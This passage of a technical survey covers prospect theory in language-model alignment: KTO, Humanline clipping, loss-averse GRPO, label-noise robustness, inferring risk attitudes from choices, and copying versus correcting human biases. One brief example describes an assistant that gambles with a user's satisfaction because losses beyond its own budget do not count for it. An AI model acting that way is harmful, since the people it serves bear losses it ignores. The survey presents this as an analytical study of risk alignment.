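and the loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$ over the data, where $\lambda_y$ is the weight for the response's label. Here $\beta$ controls how quickly the curve flattens out.

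To estimate $z_0$, KTO matches each prompt in a batch with the response to another prompt, averages the log ratios, and replaces a negative average with zero. This avoids sampling new responses, which would slow training.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, $z_0 = 2$ and both weights are 1. The model has become more likely to write each of the two responses below, one good and one bad.

| Response | Implied reward | Value | Loss |
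|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable | 10 | $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$ | 0.31 |
| Undesirable | 4 | $\sigma(-0.2) = 0.45$ | 0.55 |

The average loss is 0.43. Training lowers it by making the good response even more likely and the bad one less likely. An implied reward of 10 means that the current model is about 22,000 times as likely as the reference model to write exactly this response. In a response of 100 tokens, raising each token's probability by about 10.5% is enough to produce this ratio.

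### What KTO keeps and what it drops

KTO keeps the reference point and the S-shaped curve. Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced Tversky and Kahneman's power function with the sigmoid because the exponent made training numerically unstable. Unlike the power function, the sigmoid is bounded, so a response's value cannot exceed its weight.

Loss aversion is mainly optional in this method. The weights depend on a response's label, whereas the loss factor in prospect theory depends on whether the outcome is above or below the reference point. A desirable response therefore keeps the weight $\lambda_D$ even when its implied reward is below $z_0$. Both weights are 1 by default. For unbalanced data, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the desirable responses between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the undesirable ones, which is the reverse of loss aversion. For tasks such as preventing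 toxic output, they suggest giving the undesirable responses more total weight.

KTO drops probability weighting on the grounds that "humans do not see the full probability distribution of an LLM". This is a reasonable objection to the 1992 curve, which describes people who have been told the odds. But KTO departs further from the theory by averaging over a fixed set of responses, so its objective is neither the CPT value nor the expected utility of what the trained model will write.

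KTO also applies its value function to the implied reward, a log ratio that no one experiences as an outcome. In the example, the good response has an implied reward of 0 at the start of training and 10 later. Its distance from the reference point has grown, although a reader would see the same text. The log ratio tracks the reward, up to a constant for each prompt, once the model is optimal for the objective with the divergence penalty, but this is not guaranteed during training. Ethayarajh and colleagues write that a value function for money gambles is "almost certainly different" from how people perceive the quality of text, and KTO does not estimate its value function from anyone's choices.

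They also define a wider family of human-aware losses. A loss belongs to it if, apart from a constant, it is an average over the data of

$$a_{x,y}\; v_{x,y}\bigl(r_\theta(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_Q[r_\theta(x,Y')]\bigr),$$

where $a_{x,y}$ is a nonzero coefficient, $v_{x,y}$ never decreases, and the distribution $Q$ determines the reference point. The implied reward may also include a normalizing factor. DPO belongs to the family, with the rejected response as its reference point. So does proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that limits the size of each update. Because the definition requires neither an S-shape nor loss aversion, a loss can qualify without looking much like human valuation.

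### The results of 2024

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and Llama models with 7 to 30 billion. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the example responses that supervised fine-tuning would have used. Human-aware losses did at least as well at every size as two losses that were not human-aware, but the difference was significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. One human-aware method, a version of PPO with fixed rewards of +1 and −1, matched DPO on every model except the largest.

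Without prior supervised fine-tuning, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly on two of them. The two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models. After supervised fine-tuning, they performed about equally well. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter model, replacing DPO with KTO raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 40.0% to 53.5%.

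KTO's practical advantage is the data it can use. On the smallest Llama model, it outperformed DPO even after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable responses and raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33 to compensate. *Step-KTO* (2025) extends the method to mathematical reasoning, with a correct-or-incorrect label for each step and for the final answer.

### KTO in later comparisons

More recent evaluations have not found KTO consistently better than DPO. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) trained Qwen 2.5 models with different algorithms but the same code and data. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) trained models on preferences about summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on news articles. *Bathys* (2026) used KTO to train agents that search the web for answers to difficult questions.

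| Test | Model size | KTO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 1.5 billion | 51.2 | 49.1 |
| School mathematics | 7 billion | 80.2 | 83.9 |
| News summaries, fine-tuned on Reddit only | 8 billion | 51.1 | 38.3 |
| News summaries, fine-tuned on Reddit and news | 8 billion | 55.4 | 68.5 |
| Web search | 9 billion | 57.0 | 49.5 |
| Web search | 27 billion | 66.5 | 63.5 |

The mathematics and search scores are percentages of correct answers. The summary scores measure how often a language model judge preferred the output to a human-written summary.

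The ranking of the methods changed with model size in Li's study and with the fine-tuning data in the summary test. When Karouzos and colleagues trained on preferences that a larger model generated for news articles, KTO scored 83.0 and DPO 78.5, but plain fine-tuning on the larger model's summaries scored 83.4. In the search test, KTO did better at both model sizes, but the test had only 200 questions, so the gap for the larger of the two models was six answers.

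Li also compared 20 losses from the DPO family, including KTO, in five runs each, and found none significantly better than DPO. Li estimates that the choice of loss typically moves the mathematics score by about one percentage point, compared with about ten for the general type of training and 50 for model size. A designer with thumbs-up and thumbs-down data still has a good reason to use KTO, because DPO cannot use such data directly.

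### Humanline and perceived probabilities

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, bring back probability weighting to explain why training on responses the current model has just written (online training) usually works better than training on a fixed collection (offline training). They argue that people judge a model by the responses they believe it is likely to give. They define these perceived probabilities with the 1992 weighting function and prove that the utility estimated from the training data is close to the subjective utility if the data come from a distribution close enough to the perceived one. Fresh samples from the current model roughly follow the perceived distribution, but samples from a much better or worse model may not.

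Nobody has measured how people perceive the chances of tens of thousands of possible tokens, so Liu and colleagues assume that the curve for money gambles carries over. From it they derive a rule for dropping tokens. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a token under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model, and let $M$ be a number larger than any such ratio. The computer draws a random number $B$ between 0 and 1 and drops the token if

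$$\rho < M B, \qquad B \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\gamma, 1),$$

where $\gamma$ is the exponent of the weighting function. Because $B$ is below any level $b$ with probability $b^\gamma$, a token survives with probability $(\rho/M)^\gamma$. With $\gamma = 1$ this is ordinary rejection sampling, which turns draws from the reference model into draws from the current one.

A short calculation raises doubts about how well the rule imitates prospect theory. If the tokens come from the reference model, the survivors follow a distribution proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\gamma}\,\pi_\theta^{\gamma}$, a compromise between the two models. Suppose training has raised one token's probability from 1% to 5% and lowered all the others in proportion. With $\gamma = 0.61$, this token makes up about 2.7% of the survivors, which is less than its 5% probability under the trained model. Cumulative prospect theory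 would instead overweight this rare gain, giving it a weight of 13%, because the token is the best outcome on Liu and colleagues' scale.

They train with a two-sided version that also checks the inverse ratio. A rejected token stays in the response but does not contribute to the update.

### Clipping as distorted perception

Liu and colleagues then connect the rule to PPO and to group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several responses to a prompt and gives each an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. It makes the tokens of above-average responses more likely and those of below-average ones less likely. Both algorithms clip the ratio $\rho$ to a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Once the ratio of a token with a positive advantage passes 1.2, raising it further doesn't increase the objective.

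According to their theorem, the clipped part of these objectives is a limiting case of the two-sided rule. If the random thresholds converge to their averages, a token contributes only when its ratio lies between two fixed bounds. But a Beta distribution can concentrate at a value strictly between 0 and 1 only if both its parameters grow without limit, and $\gamma$ is at most 1 in the model of human perception. The theorem therefore shows that the family of rules is wide enough to include clipping, but not that clipping has the shape of the human curve.

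The practical method makes two changes to an existing algorithm. Every few steps, it copies the current model into the reference model just before an update, so the reference is one update behind. It also clips every token's ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before calculating the loss.

For instruction-following, Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with DPO, KTO and GRPO. Online training produced win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as those from offline training. With the two changes, offline training matched online training, and for GRPO it ran more than six times as fast. The method still needed good data, since training on the quarter of responses that were least likely under the reference model gave significantly worse results than training on the rest.

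When a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics, collecting new responses only once every 64 steps hurt ordinary GRPO, but the modified version answered 59.3% of the test problems correctly, the same as fully online training. Copying the model at every step made the rewards collapse, so it was copied less often.

Their ablations suggest that the improvement comes from the mechanics of training. Updating the reference model produced most of it, but closing the whole gap also required clipping. The random rule, which is closer to the theory of perception, performed no better than simple clipping. The same clipping range worked for mathematics, where a computer checks the answers and human perception has no obvious role. Liu and colleagues suggest that perception may still matter there because the reasoning is written in human language. An equally good explanation is that updating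 the reference model and clipping both limit how far old data can push the model.

### Loss-averse advantages

Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, apply the value curve to something closer to an outcome. Their prompts contain up to six instructions that a program can check, such as a required ending or a list of forbidden words, and the reward is the share that the response satisfies. They reshape GRPO's advantage $z$ into

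$$\tilde z = \begin{cases} 1.25 \tanh(0.8\, z) & \text{if } z \ge 0 \\ 2 \tanh(0.8\, z) & \text{if } z < 0, \end{cases}$$

where $\tanh$ is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. An advantage of 1 becomes 0.83, and an advantage of −1 becomes −1.33. The reference point is the group's average, so a response that satisfies four of five instructions counts as a loss if the others satisfied all five.

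The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the response satisfied every instruction, with eight responses per group.

| Test | Gemma, GRPO | Gemma, reshaped | Llama, GRPO | Llama, reshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 62.4 | 65.8 | 58.5 | 61.3 |
| FollowBench | 53.2 | 56.1 | 58.9 | 57.6 |
| Their own test set | 29.0 | 30.6 | 24.8 | 23.6 |

Reshaping helped the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model in all three tests, but the 3-billion-parameter Llama model in only one. With four responses per group, it helped in five of the six comparisons.

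Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues also reversed the curve so that gains counted for more than losses. This brought no consistent improvement, so they attribute the benefit of the original curve to loss aversion. The evidence is thin, because average rewards during training were similar in all versions. The direction of the asymmetry cannot matter when responses can only succeed or fail and half of a large group succeeds. A change that makes success more likely makes failure less likely by the same amount, so the expected update is proportional to the sum of the two weights, $0.83 + 1.33$, which stays the same when they are swapped. Asymmetry can change the direction of the update only if there are partial successes or if it shifts effort between prompts of different difficulty.

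Loss aversion also made the model drift further from the reference model. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues countered this with a stronger divergence penalty on below-average responses.

### Safe and unsafe driving

Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, use a KTO-style loss for simulated robots and vehicles. People or a program label segments of recorded behavior as safe or unsafe, and also say which of two segments performs the task better. The score of a segment is the discounted sum of its log ratios,

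$$\psi(\text{segment}) = \sum_t \gamma^t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

and the reference point is the average score of the recorded segments. As in KTO, a sigmoid turns the difference into a value, with separate weights for safe and unsafe segments. The program learns from the performance comparisons under the constraint that the average sigmoid value stays above a chosen level.

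The resulting policies exceeded the safety limit in three of 17 representative tasks. A method that first learned separate models of reward and cost exceeded it in 12, though it often earned more reward. In two driving tasks with human labels, 85% of the new method's test drives were safe, compared with 63% for the older method.

Gong and colleagues use prospect theory to introduce the sigmoid, but then interpret its output as the probability of correctly classifying a segment as safe or unsafe. This interpretation requires no assumption about how people value outcomes, and their main comparisons do not test the S-shape against another curve.

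### Human valuation or wrong labels

The same reading offers another explanation of why KTO works. Feedback contains mistakes, and a curve that flattens at both ends limits their effect. Suppose someone mistakenly labels a good response undesirable, and its implied reward is 50 above the reference point. With $\beta = 0.1$, the gradient of KTO's loss with respect to that reward is only $0.1 \times \sigma(5) \times \sigma(-5) \approx 0.0007$. The gradient of a logarithmic loss, $-\log \sigma$, is about 150 times as large. Ethayarajh and colleagues make this point and add that KTO may also ignore difficult examples whose labels are correct.

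The sigmoid has a second useful property, which is that $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$. Suppose a share $p$ of raters approve of a response, the rest disapprove, and $z$ is its implied reward relative to the reference point, multiplied by $\beta$. With equal weights, its average value is

$$p\,\sigma(z) + (1-p)\,\sigma(-z) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,\sigma(z).$$

Training makes the response more likely as long as $p$ is above one half. If everyone likes the response but 20% of the labels are wrong, training still makes it more likely, but the push is 60% as strong as it would be with correct labels.

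Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, proved a similar result for pairs of responses without prospect theory. They then replaced DPO's logarithmic loss with a sigmoid and deliberately reversed some of the labels. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to reference answers on the UltraFeedback data.

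| Reversed labels | Logarithmic loss | Sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.3 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 58.3 | 63.5 |
| 30% | 57.0 | 62.8 |
| 40% | 55.5 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid's lead grew from 3 points to between 5 and 6 when the researchers added errors to the data, as the noise explanation predicts. The initial 3-point lead may reflect errors that were already there.

A symmetric curve also needs to flatten to work well. A straight line satisfies the symmetry condition, but in Nishimori and colleagues' test with images of handwritten digits, it reached only 77.7% accuracy with clean labels, against 91.2% for the sigmoid. Ethayarajh and colleagues had earlier seen a worse failure when they changed KTO's curve and measured accuracy on school mathematics and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

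| Version of KTO | Mathematics | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| No reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| Logarithmic curve | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| Straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| Undesirable responses count double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| Desirable responses count double | 43.0 | 45.3 |

These results support the S-shape, but both explanations predict it, so loss aversion is a better test between them. Counting undesirable responses double, which is close to the human loss factor of 2.25, lowered both scores. The noise explanation can account for this, because unequal weights break the symmetry. With a factor of 2.25, training makes a response less likely unless more than 69% of raters approve of it. A designer might want such a rule for dangerous advice, but it makes the model more sensitive to mistaken complaints.

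The reference point also has a statistical explanation. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, train the model as a classifier that tells good responses from bad. With the same notation as for DPO, they prove that

$$-\log \sigma(a - b) < -\log \sigma(a) - \log \sigma(-b),$$

so lowering the classifier's loss on separate labels also lowers a ceiling on DPO's loss. Subtracting the same number from $a$ and $b$ leaves the left side unchanged and can bring the two sides closer together. The best number is halfway between them. In this account, the reference point is the cutoff between good and bad responses.

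Jung and colleagues found that the classifier, with the cutoff added, matched or beat DPO on some combinations of model and data. On one dataset, KTO gained only about half as much as DPO. The classifier uses a logarithmic loss, which never flattens for wrongly classified examples, so an S-shaped value curve is not necessary for learning from separate labels. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) says that this loss preserves informative gradients across samples. Similarly, *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) finds that, for a simple classifier, KTO reduces to a variant of logistic regression that gives less influence to confident examples.

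On present evidence, robustness and classification explain more of KTO's success than its resemblance to human valuation does. None of these studies tested the role of that resemblance directly. A direct test would measure how people value responses of different quality, fit a curve to each person, and check whether training with that curve satisfies that person better than training with an arbitrary one.

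The noise explanation treats disagreement as error, but users sometimes have different preferences. If 60% of users like blunt answers and 40% dislike them, KTO with equal weights makes blunt answers more likely, just as it would if the 40% had clicked the wrong button. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that favoring the majority in this way conflicts with many theories of fairness.

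## Inferring people's values from distorted choices

Most objectives discussed so far take the utility function, reference point and probability weights as given. Often a designer has only a record of people's choices and must infer what they value from it. If those people gave extra weight to losses or rare events, a learning algorithm that assumes they weighted outcomes only by their probabilities will treat the distortion as part of their values.

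### Rewards from comparisons

In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person watches two short segments of behavior and says which is better. *SENIOR* (2025), a method for choosing which segments to show, uses the standard Bradley-Terry model. The learner assigns a reward $\hat r$ to every step, adds up the rewards in each segment, and predicts that the person prefers segment 1 to segment 0 with probability

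$$P(1 \succ 0) = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_{t \in 1} \hat r_t - \sum_{t \in 0} \hat r_t\Bigr),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. A difference of 1 in total reward predicts the better segment will win 73% of the time, and a difference of 3 predicts 95%. The learner adjusts $\hat r$ until its predictions fit the answers, and a policy then maximizes the learned reward. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the learned human reward to the environment's own reward at each step, but still maximizes the expected discounted sum.

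Choosing between two recorded segments involves no gamble, because both have already happened. The model infers how much better one segment is from how consistently people choose it. The program later uses those differences to weigh good results against bad ones under uncertainty, although nobody asked those people about risk. Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023), in *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ask whether programs trained this way share their users' attitude to risk, which matters in healthcare, driving and finance.

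Asking people about gambles creates a different problem, because a learner that ignores how people distort probabilities can misjudge how bad they think an outcome is. Suppose a delivery robot's short route has a 1% risk of a breakdown that costs its owner 100. With linear utility and the 1992 weights for losses, the owner treats the 1% as 3.97% and would pay up to 3.97 to avoid the risk. A learner that assumes the owner uses the true probability would infer that a breakdown costs 397. On a route with a 50% risk of a breakdown, the learner would then pay up to 198 to avoid the risk, while the owner would pay only 45.

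### A test with simulated users

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a learner that allows for such distortions does better. A simulated robot moves among pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. It has seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. The researchers simulated each action 50 times in each scene to get a distribution of outcomes.

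They described each outcome by five features $\phi$: the smallest distance to a pedestrian, how far pedestrians had to deviate, progress toward the goal, path smoothness and the number of collisions. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, $\theta^\top \phi$, with true weights of 0.10, −0.20, 0.30, 0.05 and −0.25. It is a trajectory utility rather than a sum over steps, because the smallest distance depends on the whole run.

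Simulated users then compared pairs of actions. They preferred action $A$ to action $B$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(V(A) - V(B)))$, where $\beta$ controls how consistent their choices are. $V$ was the expected reward for some users and the CPT value of the reward for others. The table lists the two kinds of prospect-theory user, and its last row is calculated from the parameters.

| | 1992 parameters | Stronger distortion |
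|---|---|---|
| Exponent of the utility function | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Loss factor | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| Weighting exponents (gains, losses) | 0.61, 0.69 | 0.50, 0.50 |
| Weight of the worst of 50 outcomes, if it is a loss | 7.7% | 13.8% |

The first column differs slightly from the 1992 theory because Tung and colleagues put the 1992 exponents into a different weighting function, $w(p) = e^{-(-\ln p)^{\gamma}}$, which the economist Drazen Prelec proposed in 1998. The original function would give the worst outcome a weight of 6.2%.

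One learner assumed expected utility and estimated only the five feature weights. The other estimated the weights and the prospect-theory parameters together. The researchers tested both learners in new scenes and measured action regret, which is how much worse the learner's action is than the one the user would have chosen. They repeated the test with five random seeds.

When users chose according to prospect theory, the CPT learner's regret fell steadily as it saw more comparisons, while the expected-utility learner's regret stayed higher. When users chose according to expected utility, the expected-utility learner did better because the CPT learner had to estimate extra parameters from the same data.

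The study supports the CPT learner only if real people resemble the simulated ones. It had no human participants, and the CPT learner had the advantage of knowing the general form of the users' preferences. Fifty simulations per action would also usually miss very rare events. An accident with a probability of 0.1% would appear in only about 5% of sets of fifty simulations.

Tung and colleagues suggest that the CPT learner can separate what users value from how they treat risk, but action regret does not test this. A learner could overestimate the penalty for collisions, underestimate the probability weighting, and still choose the right actions. That would be enough for a designer who wants the robot to copy the user's choices, but a designer who wants to remove the distortions needs accurate feature weights and would have to compare the estimates with the true values.

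### Risk attitudes from observed behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from what people do. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, did this with ten people in a driving simulator. Each participant had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. The model assumes that the driver has a whole set of possible probabilities in mind and judges each action by the worst expected cost in the set:

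$$\rho(Z) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_q[Z].$$

Suppose a driver's set of probabilities for sudden braking runs from 5% to 30%, and the resulting crash would be a loss of 100. The driver acts on the highest probability, as if the expected loss were 30. An observer can therefore infer part of the set from the driver's choices, since a driver who accepts a loss of 20 to avoid the danger must consider a probability of at least 20% possible.

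With about a minute of training data per person, the method reproduced driving styles from highly cautious to risk neutral. It also predicted behavior better than a risk-neutral model did, especially when a collision was possible. This is better evidence than a simulation would give that real people's risk attitudes matter for inference. But the model can't represent a reference point, because adding a constant to every cost never changes how it ranks the options. It is also meant to cover attitudes only up to risk neutrality, which excludes risk seeking, such as buying a lottery ticket.

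Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sped up this kind of inference by choosing situations likely to reveal a part of the set's boundary that earlier choices had left unknown. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) is closer to prospect theory because it fits value functions with the shape found in behavioral research. Its method was tested on a grid and on a model of ride-sharing passengers. Singh and colleagues object that the method requires knowing the form of the utility function and risk measure in advance.

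*Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2024) assumes that a person maximizes $\mathbb{E}[U(G)]$, where the return $G$ describes the task and the utility function $U$ describes the person's attitude to risk. In the paper's example, someone chooses between a sure €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. Lazzati and Metelli expect that most people would take the sure €50 if they had earned nothing so far, and the gamble if they already had €1,000.

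If the chance of winning is 35%, the 1992 utility function produces both choices, even with the true probabilities. Starting from nothing, the sure €50 has a utility of 31.3 and the gamble 28.8. Starting from €1,000, the sure amount adds 19.1 and the gamble 20.0, because the curve is nearly straight that far from the reference point. A learner that ignores earlier earnings sees the same person make opposite choices in the same state, and may treat the difference as noise.

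Even when the learner knows the rewards, behavior in one environment usually fits many utility functions. If a person takes a sure 40 instead of an even chance of 0 or 100, and $U(0) = 0$, the choice shows only that $U(40)$ is at least half of $U(100)$. Lazzati and Metelli prove that utility functions that explain the same behavior can give different predictions in a new environment. Observing the person in several environments narrows the set of possible utility functions. Environments without chance don't help, because every increasing utility function then recommends the same behavior. Lazzati and Metelli leave the harder problem of learning the rewards and the utility function together for later work.

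### Unfinished trajectories

A person's expectations can also be mistaken for rewards. Two chess players who care only about winning may disagree about a sequence of moves because they expect the game to continue differently. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot that receives a reward of −1 for each step on its way to a treasure. In one segment, the robot takes one step away from the treasure, and in another it takes two steps toward it. The first segment has the higher summed reward, −1 compared with −2, but most people would prefer the second.

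They therefore score a segment by its bootstrapped return, which adds the value that the person expects after the last state:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T).$$

The learner estimates $r$ and $V$ separately and does not require the person's expectations to be correct. An alternative model scores each action by its advantage, or how it compares with the best available action. If the person thinks that the grid wraps around, so that moving off the left edge leads to the right edge, a learner using advantages can wrongly infer that the left edge is rewarding in itself.

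In an experiment on a five-by-five grid, two simulated people had the same goal, but only one believed the robot could pass through walls. The learner recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of short segments to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. It learned faster when both segments ended in the same state, because the expectations then cancel out.

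Marklund and Van Roy assume that a summed reward can represent the person's preferences between lotteries. Under this assumption, a long trajectory that visits states in certain proportions can stand in for a gamble with those probabilities, so they don't need to ask the person about lotteries. This substitution fails for someone with prospect-theory preferences, for whom a year with 10% bad days is not equivalent to a 10% chance of a bad year.

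### Loss aversion from a risk of ruin

What a person expects to happen next can also imitate prospect theory. Chen's program plays safe near failure when its prospects are good and gambles near failure when they are bad, although it maximizes an ordinary discounted sum. In the model, its position is a whole number $s$. The safe action changes the position by $d$, while the risky action raises it by $g$ with probability $p$ and otherwise lowers it by $\ell$. The reward equals the change in position, so it is linear. At 0 or below, the process stops for good, with a value of zero or less. Above that,

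$$V(s) = \max\Bigl\{\, d + \gamma V(s+d),\;\; p\,[\,g + \gamma V(s+g)\,] + (1-p)\,[-\ell + \gamma V(s-\ell)\,] \Bigr\}.$$

Chen solved this equation for 495 configurations. In growing environments, where both actions gain on average and the risky one gains more, $V$ is convex near failure and concave farther away, like the curve in prospect theory. It is convex near failure because each safe step brings the more profitable risky action one discounted step closer. In shrinking environments, $V$ is a concave staircase, but in all 69 such configurations the risky action was best in the positions nearest failure.

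To measure loss sensitivity, Chen divides the fall in $V$ after a loss by the rise in $V$ after a gain:

$$\lambda^*(s) = \frac{V(s) - V(s-\ell)}{V(s+g) - V(s)}.$$

In growing environments, this ratio settles at a fixed number far from failure. The risky action is always best there, and $V$ approaches a ceiling $V_\infty$, the value of taking risks forever without any danger of failure. The shortfall $h(s) = V_\infty - V(s)$ satisfies

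$$h(s) = \gamma\,\bigl[\,p\,h(s+g) + (1-p)\,h(s-\ell)\,\bigr],$$

so it shrinks geometrically as the program moves away from failure. If each gain multiplies the shortfall by $z$, each loss multiplies it by $z^{-k}$, where $k = \ell/g$. Substituting these factors gives

$$\gamma\,\bigl[\,pz + (1-p)\,z^{-k}\,\bigr] = 1, \qquad \bar\lambda = \frac{z^{-k} - 1}{1 - z}, \qquad 0 < z < 1.$$

With equal stakes ($k = 1$), $\bar\lambda$ is $1/z$. For $\gamma = 0.95$, it is 1.55 when $p = 0.55$, 2.14 when $p = 0.65$ and 4.34 when $p = 0.80$. The value of 2.14 is close to the 2.25 from the 1992 experiment, although the rewards do not weight losses differently from gains. The formula matched the 343 computed solutions for growing environments with a median error of 0.14%. It does not include the penalty for failure, and changing that penalty had no effect on the ratio in Chen's tests. Random variation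 in the size of the moves changed the ratio by less than 10%.

The ratio overstates how loss averse the program's choices would look. Both changes in $V$ shrink toward zero as the program moves away from failure, though one stays larger than the other. With $p = 0.65$ and equal stakes, $z$ is 0.47, so after ten more gains both changes are less than a thousandth of their former size. The immediate rewards, which count gains and losses equally, then determine the program's choices almost entirely. An observer would see strong caution near failure and almost none far from it. Chen also warns against treating the ratio as an estimate of the psychological loss factor.

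In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) find similar shifts in programs that must stop when a budget runs out. In their example, an assistant maximizes a user's total satisfaction, and the user leaves if the total falls to zero. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give a very detailed one. The last column applies when the total is 10 and one answer remains.

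| Action | Possible changes in satisfaction | Average | Average if the assistant can lose at most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | +1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Moderate answer | +10 (90%), −20 (10%) | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Very detailed answer | +10 (95%), −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9.0 |

The assistant picks the very detailed answer because anything lost beyond the first 10 doesn't affect its own score. An observer might conclude that it prefers risk. When more answers remain, the assistant also has a reason to be cautious, since a user who leaves brings no further reward. Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out that a person who uses such a program may still have to bear the losses it ignores.

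Someone who is cautious with gains, gambles with losses and seems to weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains may have a non-additive objective, or may only be avoiding ruin. To find out which, a designer can offer the same bets where ruin is impossible. Someone with a loss-averse utility function will still refuse them, while someone who was only avoiding ruin will accept. Using the bootstrapped return could also help, because it attributes the curvature to the value function $V$ instead of the reward. But the basic form of Marklund and Van Roy's theorem assumes that the end of a segment affects the future only temporarily, so it doesn't cover ruin, which is permanent.

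Probability weighting is easier to identify. Ruin changes how much each outcome is worth, but the program still averages these values using the true probabilities, so its choices between one-off gambles over the same outcomes satisfy the independence axiom. Chen's mechanism can produce the same choices as a curved utility function, but not the Allais choices, which violate the axiom. The Allais choices are therefore better evidence of weighting than any pattern of caution and gambling.

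### Copying the distortions or correcting them

Correctly identifying a person's utility function and weights doesn't settle which of them a program should use. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (*Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, 2001) propose using prospect theory to interpret people's answers and expected utility to recommend decisions. They treat both probability weighting and loss aversion as biases to remove.

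A medical question illustrates the proposal. Suppose a patient says that living with a chronic condition is exactly as good as a 90% chance of full health and a 10% chance of death. If death is worth 0 and full health 1, expected utility gives the condition a value of 0.90. But the patient may treat the condition as the reference point, so that full health is a gain of $1 - U$ and death a loss of $U$. With the 1992 parameters and otherwise linear utility, indifference then means

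$$0.712\,(1 - U) = 2.25 \times 0.170\,U,$$

which gives $U \approx 0.65$.

Suppose a doctor now offers the patient an operation with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death. Without the correction, the doctor would advise against it, because 0.80 is below 0.90, but with the correction the doctor would recommend it, because 0.80 is above 0.65. The patient, who asked for a 90% chance, would refuse the operation if asked directly, even though the corrected value favors it.

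One reason to correct measured utilities is that different methods of measuring them disagree. Another method fixes the odds of a gamble and asks people what sure outcome would be equally good. Under expected utility both methods should give the same results, but the results differ systematically, so at least one method mismeasures what people value. Bleichrodt and colleagues removed the differences in an experiment by applying their correction. In a later experiment, Abdellaoui (2008) found that utilities measured under prospect theory did not depend on the probability used in the question, and that people can seek risk even when their utility function is concave. A learner that assumed expected utility would wrongly infer that it was convex.

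Consistent measurements show that prospect theory describes the answers well, but a stable distortion can still be a preference rather than an error. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend their correction only when it is impossible to work through the biases with the person. A patient who saw the two recommendations side by side might change or confirm the original answer.

In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) argue that the choice depends on why a risk attitude matters to the person. Suppose a financial adviser secretly makes a dangerous bet with a cautious client's savings, and it pays off. If caution is only the client's strategy for getting money, the client has lost nothing of value. If the client also cares about not being exposed to risk, the bet was bad for them despite the gain.

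They apply the same distinction to programs. A program that represents someone, for example by arranging meetings in that person's name, should normally copy their attitude to risk. A program that is a tool for reaching some result can use an attitude that its developers set or limit. Copying also avoids paternalism, but it has limits, since a self-driving car should not adopt a reckless owner's taste for speed. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2025) trains language models to match the risk preferences of individual users.

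Copying people's attitudes to risk requires measuring them reliably, and Clatterbuck and colleagues doubt that hypothetical lotteries can do this. The estimated parameters change with the stakes, the probabilities and the way the question is asked, and different theories seem to fit different people, or the same person in different situations. They prefer to use people's actual behavior, or general statements about how willing they are to take risks, which are less precise but more reliable. On this view, a program that fits a full set of prospect-theory parameters to each user's lottery choices may mostly copy noise.

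### Keeping loss aversion but not the weights

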